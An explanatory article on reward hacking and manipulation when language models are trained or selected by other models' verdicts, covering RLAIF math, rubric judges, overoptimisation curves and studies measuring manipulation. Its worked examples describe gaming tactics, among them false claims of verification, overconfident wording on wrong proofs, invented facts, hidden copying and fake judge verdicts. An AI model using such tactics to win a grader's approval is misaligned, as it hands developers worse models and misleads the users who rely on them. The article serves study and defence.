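# Manipulation in language models trained to win the approval of other models

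## How one model's verdict becomes another model's reward

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains one language model using another model's ratings. The first model answers questions, the second rates the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the first to make the kinds of answers that rate better more likely. Developers use RLAIF for chat assistants, medical question-answering, search tools and other systems whose output no simple program can mark right or wrong. The first model may learn to earn good ratings without giving good answers, for example by misleading the model that rates it.

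The *policy* is the model that developers are training or selecting. The *judge* is a language model whose verdict on the policy's output supplies the *reward*, the number that training is designed to increase. *Grader* is a broader term for anything that assigns the score, including an ordinary program. The reward is always a *proxy*, a measured quantity that stands in for what the designers want.

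Developers first train a network to predict the next word across a vast body of text, then fine-tune it on example questions with good answers, which it learns to imitate. They start using graders to score what the model writes only once it can hold a conversation.

### One prompt through the loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, reprints a prompt that needs a judge because it has no answer key. In it, a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibit on ancient mysteries, each from a different culture and period, with a short account of its significance and puzzling origins. The prompt comes with a rubric of ten criteria, including exactly five artifacts, different cultures and periods, a sense of intrigue, clear and accurate communication, and engaging language.

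Suppose the policy writes four answers to the same prompt. The answers differ because a language model produces a probability for every possible next word, and the system draws each word from those probabilities. The judge receives the prompt, the rubric and one answer, and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for turning these verdicts into a single reward. Each criterion has a weight, positive for a merit and negative for a fault. Ignoring the signs, the reward is the weight of the merits present plus the weight of the faults avoided, divided by the total weight, so it lies between 0 and 1. With ten equally weighted merits, an answer that meets eight of them scores 0.8. Suppose the four answers score 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5.

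Now the update. Nearly all the algorithms in use share one shape:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer, $\theta$ is the policy's weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes $y$ when given $x$. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make $y$ more likely. The factor $A$, called the *advantage*, scales the size of that move, and a negative value reverses its direction.

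Algorithms differ mostly in how they compute $A$. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The four scores average 0.7 with a standard deviation of about 0.16, so the advantages are 0.63, 1.26, −0.63 and −1.26. The update makes the first two answers more likely and the other two less likely, pushing twice as hard on the second answer as on the first. Every word in an answer receives the same advantage, since the algorithm has no information about which sentences influenced the judge's score. The updated policy then writes new answers to new prompts, and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of batches.

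Only differences within the group count, so even when all four answers are bad, training makes the least bad one more likely. The division also removes the overall size of those differences. If a judge with a finer scale had scored the answers 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68, the advantages would have been exactly the same, and the policy would have been pushed as strongly by tiny gaps as by wide ones. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division because dividing gives extra weight to questions on which the scores barely vary.

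Left to itself, the loop moves the policy toward whatever scores highest, however strange. Developers therefore often charge the policy for drifting from where it began:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. It averages, over the policy's own answers, the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under the policy than under the starting model. The penalty is large when the policy favours answers the starting model would almost never have written, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Many developers of reasoning models dropped this penalty in 2025, according to Lambert, as training runs grew longer and the reward became harder to over-optimise.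 The reward in those runs was mostly a program's check on a final answer, so that reason for dropping the penalty no longer applies if a judge model replaces the program.

### Where the score comes from

In the museum example a general-purpose language model did the scoring on written instructions. That is a *prompted judge*. The older arrangement uses a *reward model*: a language model refitted so that it outputs one number for a prompt and an answer, and trained on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. The training rests on a formula from the statistics of paired comparison, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

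$$P(y_1 > y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

A gap of zero between two scores means even odds, and a gap of one gives the higher-scoring option about a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores to make the marked winners likely to win. Only the gaps matter, since adding ten to every score would leave the odds unchanged.

The marks can come from people, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from a model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) built several kinds of grader from Google's PaLM 2 models, including pairwise and pointwise ones. For the pairwise version, they gave a large model a text and two candidate summaries, asked which was better, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2". The order of the candidates affected the choice, especially in smaller models, so they asked again with the order reversed and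 averaged the results. They then trained a much smaller reward model on these labels, and it supplied the reward.

That reward model becomes less reliable during training, because it learned from answers the starting policy wrote and has to score text unlike them as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues therefore tried having a prompted model rate each answer individually from 1 to 10 during training. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, so a model split evenly between 7 and 8 returns 7.5. They then rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1. When both methods used a labelling model of the same small size, human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained this way to those from a policy trained with a reward model 60% of the time.

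A judge that rates responses one at a time on a bare scale has to decide what quality means, and rubrics are meant to specify it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared policies trained on rubric scores with policies trained on a judge's single overall rating. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a medical test, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. HealthBench also uses rubrics for grading, but GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice with fixed answers, so the 7% gain does not depend on a grader's judgment.

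The reward depends on the judge model as well as the rubric, because the judge has to decide whether "engaging language" is present. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports an experiment in which changing only the judge while keeping the same rubric meaningfully changed the trained policy.

The alternative to all of these is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program grades the policy's output by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against tests. The rest of the loop can stay the same. This check is a form of *ground truth*, a test of correctness that does not depend on a judge's opinion. That independence also limits its reach. The method is useful only where a verifiable answer exists, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) observes, and the curator's question has no such answer.

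### Selecting without training

A judge's verdict can also decide what users see without changing the model's weights. In *best-of-n* selection, the system generates n answers, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. On the museum prompt, it would return the answer that scored 0.9. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques to spend extra computation on a single query.

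*Rejection fine-tuning* begins in the same way. The developer collects many answers per prompt, typically 10 to 30 or more, then fine-tunes the model to imitate the highest-scored ones. The rule for selecting them matters. In Lambert's example, there are five prompts with four answers each. One rule keeps the best answer to each prompt. Another keeps the five highest-scored answers overall, which include two to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best answer scored only 0.6. Under the second rule, the grader's scores determine which prompts the model trains on as well as which answers it imitates.

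Developers also choose between whole models. They run several versions of a model on the same prompts, have a judge model compare the outputs, and keep the version that wins most often.

The difference between selection and training matters to anyone investigating a suspect model. Best-of-n can only return answers the model already writes occasionally, and with small n it seldom returns very rare ones. The effects of training compound because each round starts from the policy the last round produced, so a habit that once appeared in one answer in a thousand can become the norm. Removing the judge immediately reduces the number of misleading answers if best-of-n was letting them through, but not if training has made them common.

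### From human labels to model judges

Lambert's main reference point for this training loop is a 2017 study in which people compared short clips of a program playing Atari games, and the program learned from a model trained to predict their choices. Researchers applied the idea to language models in 2019. In 2022 OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, with a reward model trained on human comparisons of responses to about 33,000 prompts, and then for ChatGPT.

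In RLHF, a model already scores the policy's outputs during training, since no person reads each one. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic made this point in *Constitutional AI*, where they also gave part of the labelling to a model. They had a chat model write pairs of responses to prompts designed to elicit harmful content. Another model then answered a multiple-choice question about which response in each pair better satisfied a given principle. The principles came from a list of about ten, written in plain language, which the team called a constitution. The team used the model's choices to train a preference model (another name for a reward model), which supplied the reward. People still labelled the data on helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels of harm.

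Bai and colleagues wanted to supervise models with less human labour and to change the training objective without collecting new labels each time. They also wanted to make the aims of training easier to understand by stating them in ten principles that anyone can read, rather than in tens of thousands of private labels that nobody can take in. They acknowledged the risk that the method would further automate decisions and might obscure them. They also said its promise depends on the supervising model keeping pace with the model it supervises and staying aligned with its designers' intentions.

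Lee and colleagues tested whether AI labels could replace human ones outright. Human raters preferred the AI-feedback policy's summaries to those of a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time. They preferred the human-feedback policy's summaries to the baseline's 73% of the time, and the two policies tied when compared directly. On a test of harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of the AI-feedback policy's responses harmless, against 76% of the human-feedback policy's. Because people gave these verdicts, the policy must have learned more than how to score well with PaLM 2. But for summaries and helpful dialogue, the raters chose the answer they preferred, which is weaker evidence than a check for errors. Both trained policies also wrote longer answers than the baseline, which can win votes by itself, although they stayed ahead after a correction for length.

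Price also drove much of the shift from human labels to AI ones. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Lambert puts a human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and a model's at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that model labels are less noisy than human ones but more biased. This matters a great deal for manipulation because noise tends to cancel over many examples, while a consistent error in the judge remains and optimisation will tend to find it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, formally describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that a model does. What then matters is how closely the two agree and how the bias affects later learning.

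Lambert and his colleagues coined the name RLVR in late 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 made the approach famous in early 2025. For a while, much of the industry moved away from model judges and towards mathematics and code, where programs can check the answers. Judges returned when developers wanted to use the same kind of training for everything else. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, finds them in use both alongside program checks and in fields where no such check exists. In a typical recent case, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the task is to rewrite search queries in a specialised field. Experts didn't have time to grade at the scale that training needs, so the researchers had them explain their ratings of a small sample, distilled the explanations into a rubric that a model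 could apply, and checked it against expert judgments they had held back. The reward for GRPO then combined the rubric with automatic measures of retrieval.

The museum curator has no such safeguard. Suppose the answer that scored 0.8 describes five real objects in flat prose and loses two points on intrigue and engaging language, while the answer that scored 0.9 vividly describes five invented ones, each with a plausible culture and date. Only one of the ten criteria mentions accuracy, in a line about clear and organised writing, and the second answer fails only that one. A judge that did not recognise the inventions would have given it full marks. Even at 0.9, the update pushes the policy toward the invented artifacts twice as hard as toward the real ones, and it will do the same on later prompts.

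## What to count as manipulation of a model

The museum answer with five invented artifacts beat the honest one because the judge did not recognise that they were invented. This may be manipulation, or it may be an ordinary factual error that a weak judge missed. Each possibility needs a different test, so an investigator has to decide what counts as manipulation before running any.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews existing definitions of manipulation, most of them written with human targets in mind, and finds that they are based on four properties: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which of these a definition should include.

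### What evidence each property needs

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward during training. Carroll and colleagues trace incentives on a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. The system has an incentive to influence something when a path leads from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Every policy with a judge has an incentive to influence that judge, because its answer affects the verdict and the verdict is its reward. Writing good answers is one way to influence the judge.

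Investigators need evidence on whether the judge rewards anything besides quality. They can get it without involving the policy, by adding a suspect phrase to a set of answers and comparing the judge's scores with and without it. Even if the phrase raises scores, the policy may not have learned it from training on the judge, because language models also pick up manipulative writing from novels and web pages. Counting how often the model used the phrase before that training helps to separate the two sources.

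*Intent* is harder to assess. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that this is not a claim about minds or moral status. A stricter test they review, which borrows from criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefits from it. A policy that writes one answer and stops never observes the judge's score, so it may fail the observation condition while meeting the other three. The test also depends on knowing what the system foresees, which nobody can read directly from a language model's weights.

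A more practical check is to change what the policy's actions achieve and see whether it adjusts to keep its influence. Suppose a policy often claims that someone has already verified its answer. An investigator could tell it that the next judge ignores such claims but gives credit for citations. If the policy then stops making the claims and starts fabricating citations, with no further training, that is good evidence of *reward-seeking*, behaviour that depends on what the policy believes its grader rewards. If it keeps making the claims, they look more like a habit.

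*Covertness* is the degree to which the target is unaware of how the system is trying to change it. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, where the target knows about the influence and accepts it, and coercion, where the target knows about it but does not accept it. They warn against asking people whether a system influenced them, because the question itself encourages them to say yes. A model judge may be just as suggestible, so it is safer to tell the judge the relevant fact, for instance that nobody verified the answer, and have it score the answer again. A lower score means the tactic relied on the judge not knowing that fact.

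One cited definition of *harm* counts an action as harming a person who would have been better off without it. This is hard to apply to human targets, because people's views drift anyway and researchers have to guess how they would have drifted without the system. A model judge removes much of that difficulty, because the investigator can delete the suspect passage and run the same judge again from the same starting state, with no memory of the first version. The rerun shows how the passage affected the verdict, but someone still has to establish by other means whether the higher-scoring answer was worse.

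### Whether manipulation requires intent

Some definitions of manipulation require intent. Carroll and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Susser and his co-authors, who define manipulation as intentional and covert influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. Marcia Baron, another philosopher, requires only that the manipulator have an aim and be reckless about how to reach it, even if unaware of manipulating. Under either definition, a policy that finds a winning phrase by accident has only exploited an error. That should be called *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward through mistakes in the grader while the intended quality stalls or falls.

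The best argument for requiring intent is that it excludes accidents. A system tries things at random during training, and it will occasionally do something covert, harmful and well rewarded that isn't part of a pattern. Carroll and colleagues think a definition that counts these accidents as manipulation is too lax.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) instead treats manipulation as a property of a model's output and makes no claims about the model's intentions or beliefs. This approach has practical appeal because, as Carroll and colleagues concede, there is no agreed way to measure intent and no agreed threshold for how much is enough. Financial regulators differ on the same point, requiring intent for market manipulation in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

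The accident argument is also weaker for a trained policy than it first appears. The effects of training compound, so a phrase that began as a fluke can become common *because* it swayed the judge. Calling the behaviour an accident would then be wrong, even if the network has no plan.

That suggests a functional rule covering both outputs and policies. An output manipulates the judge if it contains something false, covert or pressuring that does not bear on the merits, and removing or correcting that element changes the verdict. A policy has learned to manipulate if training made such outputs more common because they scored well. The intent definition also requires that the policy produce the element because of its expected effect on the judge.

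The choice of definition depends on what it will be used for. The functional rule is enough for deciding whether to trust a judge's scores or stop a training run, because bad answers get through whether or not the policy intends to manipulate the judge. Intent matters for predicting what the policy will do next, because a habit tends to stay the same when the judge changes, while a policy that plans can look for a new way to manipulate it. It makes sense to classify by function and treat intent as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

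### Who is harmed when the judge is a model

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes two harms. Manipulation harms people as a *process* because it undermines their capacity to reason for themselves, even when the attempt fails. It may also harm them through its *outcome*, if they end up with a belief or choice that is bad for them.

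Neither harm obviously applies to a judge model. If it has no interests, a bad verdict doesn't hurt it, and if it has no autonomy, there is none to undermine. On accounts where manipulation is wrong because it undermines the target's autonomy, such a judge can be fooled but not manipulated. This is a fair objection to the word's moral overtones, but the functional rule still applies, because the judge is meant to score answers on their merits and an answer can make it score on something else.

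The harm from fooling a judge model falls on people who rely on its judgment. A forged cheque fools a bank clerk, but the account holder loses the money. Similarly, when the judge is fooled in the museum case, the developer gets a worse model and the curator goes looking for objects that do not exist.

### Four outputs

Suppose a model receives a textbook page proving that $n^3 - n$ is divisible by 6 for every whole number $n$, along with a request for a proof in its own words. The judge sees the request and the answer, but not the page, and scores the answer out of 10.

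The first output factors the expression into $(n-1)n(n+1)$. These are three consecutive numbers, so at least one is even and one is a multiple of 3. The second contains the false claim that "clearly" one of $n$ and $n^2-1$ is even and the other is a multiple of 3. When $n$ is 5, the factors are 5 and 24, and 5 is neither even nor a multiple of 3. The third repeats this wrong proof but opens with the claim that an independent checker has already verified it. The fourth is a word-for-word copy of the textbook page.

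| Output | Score | Functional definition | Definition that requires intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear correct proof | 9 | Sound persuasion | Sound persuasion |
| Confident wrong proof | 6 | Manipulation if the confident wording raised the score, otherwise a mistake the judge missed | Manipulation only if the policy also chose the wording for its effect on the judge |
| Wrong proof with false claim of verification | 9 | Manipulation | Reward hacking, until there is evidence of planning |
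| Copied page | 9 | Manipulation if hiding the source raised the score, otherwise reward hacking | Manipulation only if the policy also hid the source to raise the score |

The correct proof does not count as manipulation, even if the policy wrote it only to get a high score from the judge. Its layout may have raised the score, but a clear layout also makes a proof better.

In the confident wrong proof, the false step is what the judge was supposed to check. The suspicious part is the word "clearly", which expresses more certainty than the argument supports. An investigator can remove such words, leave the mathematics unchanged and rescore the proof. If the score drops from 6 to 3, the tone had raised it. Carroll and colleagues mention a possible real case, the authoritative manner of chat models that are wrong, which may have spread because it won over the people who rated their answers.

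The claim of verification is the easiest to classify by function. It is false, and it raises the score by three points, since the two wrong proofs are otherwise identical. But the policy may have learned to write the line because it raises the score, with no grasp of why it does, so a cautious investigator would not infer a plan from the text alone. The same caution applies to cruder cases, such as a policy that writes a fake verdict in the judge's voice.

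The copied page contains no falsehood, but the request was for the writer's own words, and the judge could not see the source. Showing the judge the source reveals whether the high score depended on concealment. If the score drops sharply, it did. If the judge still gives a 9, it isn't enforcing that part of the request, so exploiting the lapse is not covert.

### Counting cues and counting changed minds

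Outside training studies, researchers measure manipulation in two ways. A *process measure* counts manipulative cues, such as false urgency or appeals to guilt, in what the model writes. An *outcome measure* records whether the target's beliefs or choices change. The false claim of verification would count under the process measure even if the judge had ignored it.

Akbulut and colleagues used both, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant rated a public policy, an investment or a health supplement on a scale from 0 to 100, then either chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that favoured one side. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it in some chats to use manipulative cues, and in others not to deceive or invent misinformation. Participants then rated the topic again and could act on their view, for example by donating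 part of their bonus.

The team counted cues only in the policy conversations, where a model rater found them in 30.3% of responses when the instructions called for manipulation and 8.8% when they did not. But the outcomes barely differed. Among people who started on the opposite side from the model's goal, 31% switched after reading the cards, 46% after a chat without the instruction to manipulate and about 49% after a chat with it, and the difference between the two kinds of chat was well within chance. Across all three subjects, the instruction to manipulate produced significantly more change in only three of twelve comparisons. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief, while vilifying an out-group was associated with more.

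So a count of cues is a poor guide to effect, and the count itself is unreliable. The model rater was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate, measured against lay readers, on a set chosen to include difficult cases. Akbulut and colleagues call the outcome measure *persuasive* efficacy because honest arguments change minds too. No group chatted with a model that argued openly for its side, so the study can't show how much of the change came from manipulation. When the judge is a model, an investigator can better isolate each cue's effect by removing one cue at a time and rerunning the judge.

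*CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) replaced the human participants with a model. In each of its 1,000 scenarios, which range from consumer advice to emotional support, one of 13 tested models talks for four turns with GPT-4o, which plays a user. GPT-4o also judges the conversations, scoring each of 15 strategies from 0 to 10 and the user's resistance from 0 to 1. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged more than 30 points out of 150. The total score correlated with resistance at −0.89, which looks like strong evidence that process and outcome are related after all.

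The evidence from these two scores is much weaker than it looks, because the same judge produces both in a single pass. A dialogue it classes as manipulative is likely to get a high score for one and a low score for the other. The simulated user is instructed to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the model targets a weakness. The judge is instructed not to give zeros lightly, and its scores correlated at only 0.459 with those of human annotators.

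CogManip also shows how easily a test can itself create the appearance of intent. The judge looks for strategic planning in the tested model's written thoughts and replies. But the prompt gives the model a hidden target and a description of the user's vulnerabilities, then orders it to write down how it will pursue the target next, so any obedient model will produce a plan. The scores are informative about how models carry out an instruction to steer someone, but they are weak evidence of whether a model would form such a plan unprompted.

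Zaman and colleagues checked behaviour against recorded facts wherever they could and did not use model raters for their main measures. They ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings, including a sale, a negotiation and a debate. A seller counts as manipulative if its answers misstate or obscure the product record, and a negotiator does if it overstates a private valuation by more than 10%. Within each setting, the researchers varied the rewards, the difficulty of succeeding honestly, and the instructions, which ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it.

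The models' rankings in one setting hardly predicted their rankings in another. Across the first five settings, the average rank correlation was 0.055, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in the sale. With only six models, these correlations are imprecise, and the settings may not all measure the same thing. In a game about a shared fund, the measure is the share of tokens a player keeps, so a player who contributes nothing and never speaks gets the maximum score. That is selfish, but it's a stretch to call it manipulation. A functional definition becomes this loose when it doesn't require that something misleading influenced the target. Even so, low manipulation in one setting is weak evidence of low manipulation in another.

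The debate is the closest match to a policy facing a judge. One model argued for a false claim against Claude Opus 4.7, which argued for the truth, and three juror models reported their beliefs before and after. Permission to manipulate made almost no difference to how far the jurors' beliefs moved. Their starting beliefs had about four times the effect of the next strongest factor, so an investigator can learn little about a debater's methods from its success rate without also knowing what the jurors believed before it spoke.

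## How the design of the reward decides what gets gamed

A policy can profit from misleading its judge only where the judge makes mistakes in its favour, and whoever designs the reward has a large say in which mistakes those are. Split the judge's score in two:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + e(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, on the judge's own scale, and $e$ is the judge's error. A large positive $e$ means the judge overrates the answer. The training algorithm receives only the sum of $q$ and $e$.

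### Why training finds the errors

With a KL penalty, training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the policy's divergence from the starting model. One policy does this best:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy wins, solve the formula for $r$ and put the result back into the objective, which becomes

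$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is optimal.

Now compare two answers, $a$ and $b$, to the same prompt:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} \times e^{(q_a - q_b)/\beta} \times e^{(e_a - e_b)/\beta}$$

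Quality and error affect the score in the same way, so a tenth of a point of error changes an answer's probability as much as a tenth of a point of quality. Lowering $\beta$ strengthens both effects. Once $\beta$ is low enough, the policy almost always gives the highest-scoring answer, however rare that answer was at the start.

Suppose a policy answers questions that have one right answer. At first, 60% of its answers are correct, 39% are wrong with no assurance, and 1% are wrong with a false assurance, such as a claim that someone has checked the answer. The judge scores these three kinds of answer 0.80, 0.30 and 0.95. If a wrong answer deserves 0.30, the assurance inflates the score by 0.65.

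| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Correct | Plainly wrong | Wrong with false assurance | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 0.4% | 7% | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 75% | under 0.01% | 25% | 0.84 |
| 0.025 | 13% | under 0.01% | 87% | 0.93 |

Mild optimisation improves this policy because its most common fault is plain wrong answers, which the judge correctly marks down. Accuracy peaks at about 94%, near a $\beta$ of 0.13. With further optimisation, hardly any plain wrong answers remain, and the policy can raise the reward only by replacing correct answers with falsely assured ones. The mean reward rises throughout, so someone watching only that number would think the last policy was the best.

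The false assurance overtakes the correct answer when $\beta$ drops below the gap between their scores divided by the logarithm of the starting ratio of correct answers to false assurances. Here the threshold is $0.15/\ln 60$, or about 0.037. If the assurance had started at one answer in a million, about ten thousand times rarer, the threshold would be about 0.011, lower by a factor of only about three, so rarity gives limited protection. Scoring the assurance below the correct answer protects completely. Had the judge given it 0.79, still a gross overestimate, it would not have overtaken the correct answer at any $\beta$.

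Selecting among samples without training has the same problem. With best-of-n on this policy, accuracy falls from 94% at four samples to 85% at sixteen and 37% at a hundred, because a larger batch is more likely to contain at least one false assurance.

The formula describes where a run would end up if it never stopped, but a real run can reinforce only the answers the policy writes. If each training step draws 512 answers, a trick that makes up 1% of them appears about five times per step. A one-in-a-million trick appears about once in 2,000 steps, which is longer than many runs last. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses this to forecast which tricks a policy will learn. For each family of worthless answers, such as gibberish or a stock opening line of reasoning, it combines how often the policy writes them with how often the judge wrongly accepts them to get an expected number of rewarded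 fakes per step. The paper estimates that a policy exploited one engineered judge at a scale of about 300 rewarded fakes over 300 steps. Against another judge, two of the families came to fewer than 0.17 per step, or about 50 over the whole run, so the researchers did not train against that judge. Skipping that training was sensible, but it left the forecast that the judge was safe untested.

The formula also lets each answer's probability move separately, whereas a neural network generalises from the answers its judge scored too highly to questions it has not seen. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examines which errors carry over to new questions in 173 judge-trained runs. Errors that follow something visible in the question or the answer carry over, but errors placed by a rule no model could detect do not, and the paper uses these as the zero point of its scale. In the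 extreme case, a Granite model trained without a KL penalty ended up giving the same invented sentence in reply to 590 of 718 held-out questions, because its judge rewarded that sentence. Two other runs of the same kind did not end that way. An investigator should therefore worry most about errors with a recognisable trigger, such as a phrase, a layout or a type of question.

### Goodhart's law and definitions of reward hacking

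The general pattern is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." There are several ways for this to happen, and they differ in how much damage they do. The mildest is called *regressional*. Suppose the judge's error is random noise, independent of quality, and both are normally distributed. Then the expected quality of an answer with score $r$ is

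$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = \mathbb{E}[q] + \left(r - \mathbb{E}[r]\right)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If noise in the scores varies as much as answer quality, an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. A higher score still means a better answer on average, so selecting more strictly for high scores never lowers the expected quality.

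Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this result to argue that some other effect must be involved when quality falls as the score rises. They mainly suspect the *extremal* kind, in which optimisation pushes answers outside the range where the grader's judgment was any good. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the grader's training data, and the grader then keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. In the *causal* kind, length and quality go together only because informative answers tend to be long, so adding words doesn't add information. The *adversarial* kind, in which the policy actively manipulates the grader, is closest to manipulation in the sense used here. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for this, and warned that their results might not hold for models capable of it.

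Reward hacking has a loose formal definition and a strict one. In 2022 Joar Skalse and others called a proxy *hackable* if some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. In the worked example, moving from a $\beta$ of 0.1 to 0.05 is such a change. Trivial cases aside, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) summarise the result in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Hardly any judge will do that, so calling a judge hackable tells us very little. A claim about a particular policy needs the stricter notion of *overoptimisation*, a stretch of training in which the proxy rose and the true reward fell.

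### The measured curves

To locate that stretch, a researcher needs the true reward for thousands of answers, and human labels on that scale are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and held back a tenth for validation. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest, and then optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

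They measured distance travelled as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. In best-of-n the divergence follows from n alone, as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Two formulas fit the gold score, with $\gamma$ written here for the constant they call $\beta$, to keep it apart from the penalty weight:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$$

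The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ differ between the two methods, but in each, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\gamma$. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\gamma - 1$ and then falls more gradually. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it held up to n = 60,000, which is much stronger evidence for the formula than fitting it after the fact.

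Larger proxies had a smaller $\gamma$, so their scores stayed trustworthy for longer. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but contrary to the researchers' expectations, its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Surprisingly, the KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve and didn't lead to a better one, although Gao and colleagues suspected that this depended on their training settings.

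*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. The curve that describes overoptimization in reinforcement learning fit the results for these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic fit. GPT-4's preferences stood in for the gold score.

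Aouad and colleagues give a rule, missing from the 2022 study, for how much data a given amount of optimisation needs. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. Because of the logarithm, even doubling the comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 raises the best achievable gain by less than 3% in the most favourable version of their bound. The rule covers only graders fitted to comparisons. With a judge that works from written instructions, the designer has no $M$ to increase, so the remaining design choices matter more.

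All of these curves are based on the scores of a single gold model, which are assumed to be correct. They don't show errors that the gold model shares with the proxy, so if anything they understate the problem.

### What the judge is shown

A policy has fewer ways to mislead a judge that sees less of its response. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* the judge receives the question, a reference answer and only the contents of the policy's final answer box, so it never sees a persuasive argument made earlier in the response. If a response has no box, the program sends the judge the last 1,000 characters instead. The worthless strings in that study contain no box, so the judge receives them in full.

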